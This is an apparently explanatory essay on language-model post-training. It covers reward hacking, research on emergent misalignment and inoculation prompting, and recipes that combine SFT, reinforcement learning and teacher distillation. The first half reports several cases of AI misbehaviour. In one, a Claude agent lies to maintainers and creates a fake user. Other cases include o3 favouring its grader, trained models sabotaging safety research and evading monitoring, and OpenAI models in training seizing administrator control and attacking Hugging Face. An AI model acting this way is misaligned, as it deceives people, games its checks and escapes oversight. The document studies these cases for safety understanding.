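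Christiano's example came from a test by the UK AI Security Institute. A Claude agent, trying to complete a challenge, posted malicious code on GitHub. When the project's maintainers got in its way, it lied to them and set up a second, fake user to argue that its request was reasonable.

In another of the lectures, Christiano added that models can recognise when someone is testing them and adjust what they do (Gibbs, 2026, *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*). If so, good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence of good behaviour elsewhere, as Cotra's argument implies. Christiano's probabilities also depend on much besides reward hacking. He thinks there is perhaps a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year if development doesn't slow, and a reader who doubts that will estimate a lower risk even if they accept all four premises.

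### Is the score a goal or only a cause?

In his 2022 essay *Reward Is Not the Optimization Target*, Alex Turner objected to the fourth premise. In most reinforcement learning, reward is not something the model receives and comes to want, though people often describe it that way. In GRPO, for instance, the model never reads its score, which only determines the update. The update strengthens whatever inside the model led to the successful attempt.

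On this view, reward shapes habits, but the same reward can fit several different habits. A model that has passed many coding tests may have learned to write working programs, to look for tests and satisfy them, or to do what its user seems to want. It may also have learned to want a high score for its own sake, but nothing in the training procedure singles out that result. Similarly, evolution and pleasure shaped what people care about, yet most people don't want to spend their lives with an electrode in the brain's pleasure centre.

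Turner is right about the mechanism, and it doesn't follow that a model wants reward just because it was trained on reward. But this doesn't show that the habits are harmless. A model could also learn the habit of finding out how its work will be checked and satisfying the check. If it applied that habit everywhere, it would behave much like a model that wants high scores. METR's results fit either description. METR points out that its evaluations give the model no reward, so o3's hacking there must come from its training.

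Researchers can tell a fixed habit from something more like a goal by changing what the model believes about the grader and seeing whether its behaviour changes to match. OpenAI and Apollo Research, a company that tests AI systems for deception, did this with o3. According to Rogero, they fine-tuned it to hold certain beliefs about what users, developers and the grading program preferred, then tested it in cases where the grader's preferences conflicted with people's instructions. It strongly favoured the grader, increasingly so as training progressed.

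o3 adjusted to a newly described grader, which a model that had only memorised tricks would not have done. So it had learned something quite general about working out what scores well. Turner could still call this a habit, but the difference between a habit and a goal matters less here for predicting what the model will do. It still matters for what the model would do with power, because looking for the grader in every task doesn't by itself give a model any goal beyond the task.

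### When a model that learned to cheat did other things

Anthropic's researchers studied the "related aims" of the fourth premise in an experiment published in November 2025, *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. They gave a pretrained model information about ways to cheat on coding tests, then trained it by reinforcement learning on coding tasks from Anthropic's own collection that they knew could be exploited. As expected, the model learned to cheat.

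The model also began to misbehave in ways that training had not rewarded. Rogero lists deception, interference with monitoring and sabotage of safety research. The result resembles the emergent misalignment that follows fine-tuning on insecure code, except that nobody had written bad examples for this model to copy. It found ways to cheat on its own, and an ordinary reward for passing tests reinforced them.

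The researchers then tried the usual repair, reinforcement learning on human preferences with chat-style prompts. The misbehaviour disappeared in casual conversation but remained in more complex tasks where the model worked as an agent. The repair probably changed the model's behaviour only in the situations it covered, a limit that applies to any training signal, and the model could distinguish a friendly question from a long programming job. This is awkward for developers because chats are the easiest thing to test, and a model in this state would have looked fine in them.

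Inoculation prompting, which had worked for insecure code, did better. With training prompts that permitted the shortcut, the model still took it and got the reward, but mostly did not develop the other misbehaviour.

Permission to use the shortcut made a difference even though the scores were the same. It should have made no difference if rewarding the shortcut were enough to make a model pursue scores by any means. The account of post-training as choosing a character explains this more easily, because cheating is evidence of bad character only when nobody has allowed it. The same reasoning applied to insecure code that the user had asked for.

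This counts against the simplest version of the fourth premise, in which reward itself becomes the goal. But it isn't very reassuring, because developers don't normally give permission and may not know in advance which tasks have a loophole. The misbehaviour that spread without permission was also at least as worrying as score-seeking would have been. According to Rogero, researchers still don't understand well why inoculation works, and the experimenters recommend it only as one protection among several. Inoculation also doesn't make the model write a sorting function that works. *Conditional Misalignment*, an April 2026 paper that Rogero also cites, found that common interventions can hide this kind of misalignment until something in the context triggers it.

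The experiment may not fully apply to ordinary training. The researchers gave the model knowledge of the shortcuts and chose tasks with known flaws, so it cheated far more than a developer would normally tolerate. This design is reasonable for studying what follows from cheating, but it can't show how much cheating is needed to produce the effect. Much of the misbehaviour also appeared in situations the researchers had constructed to reveal it.

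Later work reproduces parts of the result in other settings. Khalifa and Khan found that reinforcement learning spread reward hacking beyond the kind of task in which their open models had learned it. This supports the claim that reward hacking generalizes, though hacking other kinds of task is a smaller step than committing sabotage.

*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) comes closer to the original. Its training environment has 103 coding problems with deliberately wrong tests, which a model can pass only by cheating. A second version with the loopholes closed serves as a comparison. The researchers tried to prevent hacking from making the model misaligned by first training it on about 56,000 synthetic documents that described reward hacking as compatible with being a well-behaved assistant. The model still became misaligned after hacking.

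That is surprising if permission works by changing what cheating implies about the Assistant, since the documents were meant to change the same thing. Perhaps, as the title suggests, the model could repeat what the documents said without the belief affecting how it learned from its own attempts. A permission in the prompt, by contrast, is in front of the model during every attempt. Either way, developers can't assume that a general statement of policy will have the same effect as a specific instruction.

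The most serious case so far happened outside any planned experiment. For more than two months in 2026, by Rogero's account, OpenAI models in training exploited an internal system for managing software, first to pass messages to one another and later to gain administrator control. OpenAI noticed only when the system crashed in early July. It withdrew the models' access, fixed the flaws and continued training. Within days the models had found another way to communicate, and they soon reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and benchmarks. Cotra, who now studies such risks at METR, co-wrote an independent investigation with two others and discussed it with Patel (2026) in *Ajeya Cotra*.

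The models took administrator control, apparently to cheat on the tests they had been given. If so, the attack is evidence that pursuit of a score can extend far beyond the task, not that the models wanted power for its own sake. Cotra's 2022 argument requires little more than this, because a model can seek control without valuing it if control helps with whatever it was trained to do. In this case, training continued while the method was working.

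## How the three signals are combined

The longer a model trains on a reward it can game, the more chances it has to find the flaw. Developers can limit this by choosing when each reward enters training, how much data it gets and how heavily it counts. Few developers publish these choices in full. Chang and colleagues complain that accounts of post-training rarely include the details another team would need to repeat the work, and name Tülu 3 as one of the exceptions.

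### Four recipes

| Model | Order of training |
|---|---|
| Tülu 3 (2024) | Examples, then comparisons, then graded tasks |
| ZAYA1-8B (May 2026) | Examples, then three stages of graded tasks, then chat and instruction following |
| Rufus-Air (September 2026) | Examples, then reasoning, coding, instruction following and three kinds of agent task, then chat |
| Beam (November 2026) | Two separate models, each with examples and then reinforcement learning, merged at the end |

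Tülu 3's training ended with the graded tasks, whereas Zyphra trained ZAYA1-8B, a small reasoning model, on them before chat. Washbourne, Iyer and colleagues (2026) explain in *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* that they wanted to get as much ability as possible from checkable rewards before training on preferences. The examples came to 660 billion tokens, about five times as much text as Rufus-Air processed in its three passes. Three-quarters of ZAYA1-8B's tokens were long written reasoning. Reinforcement learning then took 1,480 steps on puzzles, mathematics and code, followed by 384 on chat, style and instruction following.

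The team didn't test this order against any other. It compared the model before and after all the reinforcement learning, but not after each stage. Its headline mathematics and coding results come from a version saved before the chat stage, so they can't show whether that stage did any harm.

Chang and colleagues ordered Rufus-Air's training stages partly by how easily the model could exploit each reward. Instruction following came early, although a judging model graded it, because the base model was already close to the desired behaviour and exploiting the reward would have raised its score little. Open-ended chat came last. They point out that this order doesn't protect earlier gains, since every later stage changes the same weights, but most gains survived. The model scored 75.9 on a coding benchmark after the coding stage and 76.4 at the end, though its score for repairing real software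 fell from 67.8 to 65.6. In creative writing, its final win rate was 53.0%, below the 60.3% of the official assistant that another company had made from the same base model.

The closed laboratories disclose less. Anthropic has described how Claude models use its constitution to write and rank training answers, OpenAI has named a reward it added to GPT-4o, and Google DeepMind has compared fine-tuned Gemini models with the finished products. None of these accounts gives the full data mixture or the reward weights, so outsiders can't tell how much each signal contributes to Claude, ChatGPT or Gemini.

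### Why examples come first

All four recipes start with examples, because reinforcement learning can only strengthen what the model already does at least occasionally. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* expresses this as an equation.

Suppose a behaviour appears in a fraction p of attempts, and attempts that contain it score g standard deviations higher than those that don't. The average attempt then scores pg above the attempts without the behaviour. Attempts with it therefore have an advantage of g(1 − p), and attempts without it have −gp. Each kind of attempt shifts the policy in proportion to how common it is and how large its advantage is. This raises the logarithm of the behaviour's weight by k · p · g(1 − p) and lowers that of the alternatives by the same amount, where k is a constant of the training recipe. The behaviour's log-odds, L = log(p / (1 − p)), therefore change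 at the rate

dL/dt = 2k · g · p(1 − p)

For example, suppose a reward is higher for answers that ask how runny the user wants the yolk. If 10% of a model's answers include this question, p(1 − p) is 0.09. If 0.1% of another model's answers include it, p(1 − p) is about 0.001, so the log-odds start moving about 90 times more slowly. Solving the equation shows that the second model needs about 76 times as many updates before half of its answers include the question. Using example conversations to raise its rate from 0.1% to 10% would avoid nearly 99% of those updates.

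The comparison assumes g is the same in both cases, which is reasonable when the behaviour is one small influence on the score among many. If the behaviour alone decides the score, a rare success stands out more from its group, and the ratio falls from 90 to about 9.5.

Under the same equation, a bad habit that appears in 99.9% of attempts changes as slowly as a good one that appears in 0.1%, because there are almost no better attempts to compare it with. If example conversations teach the model to make a mistake nearly every time, that mistake can therefore be hard to correct with rewards.

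Reflection's large test used a companion equation, in which the average reward rises in proportion to the spread of scores within each group. The team fitted the constant on one run and predicted the gains in each part of the reward across 318 runs. Predicted and actual gains had a correlation of 0.79, compared with 0.46 for a simpler prediction based on the best of several attempts. The equation therefore accounts for 62% of the variation in gains, and the simpler prediction for 21%. The team also used the first equation to forecast whether a change in the reward would suppress habits such as unnecessary formatting, and reports that it predicted the direction correctly.

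Example conversations can affect how quickly reinforcement learning improves a model, even when they don't change its score beforehand. Reflection rewrote the reasoning in its chat examples to be shorter and less formulaic. Fine-tuning on the rewritten examples gave the same conversation score as fine-tuning on the originals, but the same reinforcement learning then raised the score much faster. The team found this surprising and didn't explain it.

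More examples aren't always better preparation, however. *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) reviews work that found SFT helps later reinforcement learning mainly when the base model is weak, and can do harm when it is strong. Versions saved early in fine-tuning were sometimes better starting points than finished ones. The survey also reports that software bugs had made some alternatives seem better than the usual order of SFT and then reinforcement learning. Once researchers fixed the bugs, the usual order did best.

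### What each method does to the rest of the model

The two methods also differ in how they affect tasks outside the training data. In *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) trained an 11-billion-weight Llama model on two tasks, then tested it under different rules. In a card game, the model had to combine four cards to make 24. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In a navigation task, the model learned to give compass directions, then had to use "left" and "right". Each task had a text-only version and a version with pictures.

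| Task under the new rules | Before | After reinforcement learning | After SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards, text | 11.5% | 15.0% | 3.4% |
| Cards, pictures | 11.2% | 14.2% | 5.6% |
| Navigation, text | 80.8% | 91.8% | 1.3% |
| Navigation, pictures | 35.7% | 45.0% | 2.5% |

A fall from 80.8% to 1.3% probably doesn't mean that the model lost the ability to navigate, since a model that kept answering "northeast" when the rules called for "slightly right" would score about that badly. This is still a failure to generalise, but a narrow one. Reinforcement learning also benefited from examples, because the researchers first fine-tuned the model on them to stabilise its output format.

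*RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) examined how much a model forgets when it is trained on a new task. The researchers trained a 3-billion-weight Qwen model on mathematics, science questions or tool use, then tested it on six unrelated benchmarks. They tried dozens of settings for both SFT and GRPO, without a KL penalty. When the two methods did equally well on the new task, GRPO left the benchmark scores nearly unchanged, while SFT lowered them substantially.

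The amount of forgetting depended on how much the model's answers to the new task had changed, as measured by KL divergence. This measure accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small image-recognition experiment and 71% in the language models.

Reinforcement learning tends to move a model less than SFT does. Suppose a model describes a correct boiling-water method 40% of the time, a correct cold-water method 20% of the time, and something wrong the other 40%. If both correct methods earn the reward, the always-correct policy closest to the original drops the wrong answers and keeps the two methods in the same proportion, at 67% and 33%. Its divergence from the original is 0.51. If all the example conversations use cold water, SFT pushes the model toward always using that method, which would be a divergence of 1.61.

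It follows that SFT on the right examples should cause little forgetting. The researchers confirmed this in the image experiment, where SFT on labels chosen to minimize the divergence caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning did. They also tested whether learning from failures made the difference. An on-policy method that didn't use failed attempts caused about as little forgetting as GRPO, while an off-policy method that used them behaved like SFT. In this comparison, forgetting depended on whether the model trained on its own text.

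Work from 2026 has weakened the contrast. In *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out that reinforcement learning usually gets more data. In their experiments on mathematics problems, reinforcement learning used eight attempts per problem, while SFT used one correct solution. Reinforcement learning raised a 7-billion-weight Qwen model's average score on 12 other kinds of reasoning test from 33.8 to 43.8, and SFT did less well. When they gave SFT as many attempts as reinforcement learning used, about 138,000 including the wrong ones, SFT did as well or better.

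This is a fairer comparison of quantity, but SFT benefited from earlier reinforcement learning. In the mixture that beat reinforcement learning, 90% of the examples came from a model already trained with it. Some of the differences also seem to come from formatting problems. For example, a model fine-tuned on a stronger model's solutions scored 1.1% on a test with up to ten options per question, far worse than guessing.

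The length of training matters too. In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-14B-Base on 20,480 mathematics solutions with long written reasoning. After one pass through the data, the model had improved little in other subjects and got worse at some. After eight passes, its coding score had risen from 37.5% to 55.1% and its science score from 44.1% to 63.3%. A researcher who stopped after one pass would have concluded that SFT doesn't generalise. Weaker models gained less, and some mainly learned to write longer responses.

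Reinforcement learning can also cause forgetting. *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training* (2026) found that models can lose the ability to solve some of the problems they are training on, which offsets part of their gains on others. *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) adds that a KL penalty on the current task protects older skills only if the old and new prompts are similar.

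Beam, a far larger model, trained only on mathematics, science and contest programming for about a quarter of its main run, and its software-engineering scores didn't fall. Its score on a web-search benchmark rose from 50.1 to 57.9 before it had trained on any search tasks.

### When the signals conflict

Two rewards conflict when a change that raises one lowers the other. Meta's reward for hearts made its model somewhat less helpful and safe, and OpenAI thinks its changes to GPT-4o weakened the reward that had been limiting flattery. Reflection found that different kinds of task can conflict too. It trained Beam's alignment model to help simulated customers who left out details, which required it to ask questions. The model then began asking needless questions in ordinary conversation.

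Training on examples can also improve one ability while weakening others. Ren and colleagues trained models on the same mathematics solutions with and without the written reasoning. Qwen3-14B solved 66.0% of the problems in a mathematics contest when trained with the reasoning, compared with 17.0% when trained without it. But its instruction-following score was lower with the reasoning, at 68.9% compared with 71.7%, and the two other models in the comparison showed the same pattern. Training with the reasoning also made the models less safe, even though the examples were about mathematics. When a request was harmful, the models sometimes produced reasoning that justified complying, for instance that the request was for educational purposes.

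The simplest way to settle a conflict between rewards is to take a weighted sum, but a high score on one can then make up for failure on another. Suppose a user asks for an answer under 50 words. A charming answer that breaks the limit scores 0.9 for quality, and a plain one that keeps to it scores 0.6. If keeping to the limit adds 0.2, the charming answer still wins by 0.9 to 0.8. Washbourne and colleagues avoided this with a *gate*, which sets the reward to zero if the answer breaks the instruction and otherwise uses the quality score. The plain answer then gets 0.6 and the charming one gets 0.

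Reflection dealt with the needless questions in a similar way, by multiplying the quality score by penalties from two graders. One flagged unnecessary content, such as follow-up questions. The other flagged missing content, such as an answer the model could have given instead of asking for clarification. The team weighted each type of flag by how often human raters agreed with it, and the questions became less common.

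Developers can also use separate prompts for separate rewards, so that no answer is scored by two graders with conflicting criteria. Beam's reward for admitting ignorance, for example, applied only to short factual questions. But the rewards still change the same weights, which is how the needless questions spread from one set of prompts to another.

When principles conflict, the higher-ranked one should take priority. Reflection puts safety and the model's identity as an AI assistant first, and no instruction can override them. Accuracy and instruction following come next, and then helpfulness, which covers style and other defaults that a user can change. The ranking affects the model only as far as the examples and graders reflect it, because gradient updates don't take it into account directly.

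### Training two teachers

Reflection's most thorough solution was to train two models from the same checkpoint. The *agentic teacher* learned reasoning, coding and other long tasks, mostly through the large reinforcement-learning run described earlier. The *alignment teacher* learned to converse, follow instructions, behave safely and admit ignorance. These were its example conversations:

| Example data | Share of examples | Share of tokens |
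|---|---|---|
| Shared with the agentic teacher | 57.96% | 56.18% |
| Working with users and tools | 17.33% | 9.99% |
| Conversations with several turns | 15.10% | 24.53% |
| Questions about long documents | 3.78% | 8.56% |
| Instructions over several turns | 2.83% | 0.51% |
| Safety | 1.62% | 0.18% |
| Admitting ignorance | 0.91% | 0.03% |
| Identity as an AI assistant | 0.48% | 0.01% |

Safety ranks first but makes up less than 0.2% of the tokens. The examples only had to make the behaviour common enough for reinforcement learning to strengthen it.

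For open-ended conversation, a judging model compared each answer with a fixed answer from another model. The team checked its judgements against new human ratings every two weeks, because raters' priorities shifted from completeness towards focus as the answers improved. In the first version of this training, scores rose and then collapsed as the model learned to exploit the judge. After the team fixed this, its automatic evaluation predicted that people would prefer Beam to GLM 5.2, another open model, 56.5% of the time, close to the measured 56.3%.

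### Merging them

The team then combined the teachers by *on-policy distillation*, in which a student model writes its own text and a teacher supplies the probabilities the student should have given each token.

1. The student starts from the same checkpoint as the teachers. It first goes through SFT on both teachers' example data, plus new answers written by the finished teachers.
2. At each training step, the student makes eight attempts at each of 512 tasks.
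3. Software assigns a teacher to each attempt. The agentic teacher takes mathematics, coding and search. The alignment teacher takes conversation, safety, identity and factual questions. For instruction following and long documents, the software picks one at random.
4. The teacher writes nothing. It reads the student's attempt and, at every position, computes its own probabilities for the next token.
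5. The loss is the KL divergence of the student's probabilities from the teacher's, averaged over all positions. A gradient update reduces it.

Suppose the student has written "Boil the egg for" and gives "eight" and "two" a probability of 0.5 each, while the teacher gives them 0.9 and 0.1. The loss at that position is 0.51, and the update moves the student toward "eight". The student gets a target at every token instead of a single score for the whole attempt. As in DAgger, it also trains in situations its own choices led to, which ordinary SFT doesn't offer. This stage uses no test suites or reward models, so the student can learn from them only through what the teachers learned.

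| Test | Agentic teacher | Alignment teacher | Merged model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software engineering (DeepSWE) | 43.4 | – | 40.2 |
| Software engineering (SWE-bench Pro) | 62.2 | – | 67.1 |
| Mathematics (AIME 2026) | 97.3 | – | 96.9 |
| Tool use in banking | – | 26.0 | 35.1 |
| Reasoning over long documents | 66.3 | 78.0 | 78.7 |
| Factual questions (AA-Omniscience) | 0.2 | 10.7 | 11.3 |

The merged model lost a little in some places and beat both teachers in others. The gain in banking probably comes from the combination, since banking tasks need both careful reasoning and attention to the customer. (The last row used different sampling settings from the earlier score of 10.8.)

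Reflection tested for *split-braining*, in which the merged model behaves like one teacher or the other depending on what the prompt looks like. It put hard problems inside casual conversations, and the model reasoned about as well as before. But some separation between the teachers evidently remained, because models sometimes ignored a small change to a technical prompt, such as a request for a different output format, until the prompt looked more like a conversation.

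Other developers have merged more teachers. *Motif 3* used seven, *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) used five, and *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) used twelve. The KAT-Coder team chose this method because simpler ones, such as averaging the models' weights or fine-tuning on one subject after another, often improved one skill but weakened another.

It isn't settled whether the extra effort is necessary. *Strong Starts, Simple Recipes* (2026) cites work in which well-tuned SFT on the teachers' answers matched on-policy distillation, and combining the weights recovered most of the gains. According to *Branch and Consolidate* (2026), SFT can recover most of the gain when the teachers are still close to the student. When Reflection tried SFT alone, the student didn't reach the level of both teachers. Beam's agentic teacher had an exceptionally long training run, so it may have moved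 too far from the student for SFT to work.

### Tracing a behaviour to one signal

Separate teachers make it easier to see where a behaviour came from. Only the alignment teacher was trained to admit ignorance, and it scored 10.7 on AA-Omniscience, compared with 0.2 for the agentic teacher. But the two teachers' training differed in many other ways, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of rewarding "I don't know".

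The signals are also combined before they reach the model. Reflection built some of its tool-use examples from attempts that had received full marks from a grader. A model trained on them learns by imitation, but the grader's scores determined which attempts it would imitate. Similarly, human ratings shaped the judge that scored Beam's conversations.

Comparing versions of the model saved after each training stage can also mislead. When Reflection rewrote its examples, the benefit appeared only during reinforcement learning, so this comparison would have attributed the benefit to the reward rather than to the rewritten examples. If a behaviour needs both an example to introduce it and a reward to spread it, removing either one removes the whole effect, so there is no correct way to divide the credit between them.

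Researchers can still measure what one ingredient adds to a training recipe by changing it and keeping everything else the same. Meta varied only the weight on hearts, so the extra goodbyes must have come from that reward. For a model the size of Beam, each comparison could mean repeating weeks of training on thousands of chips.
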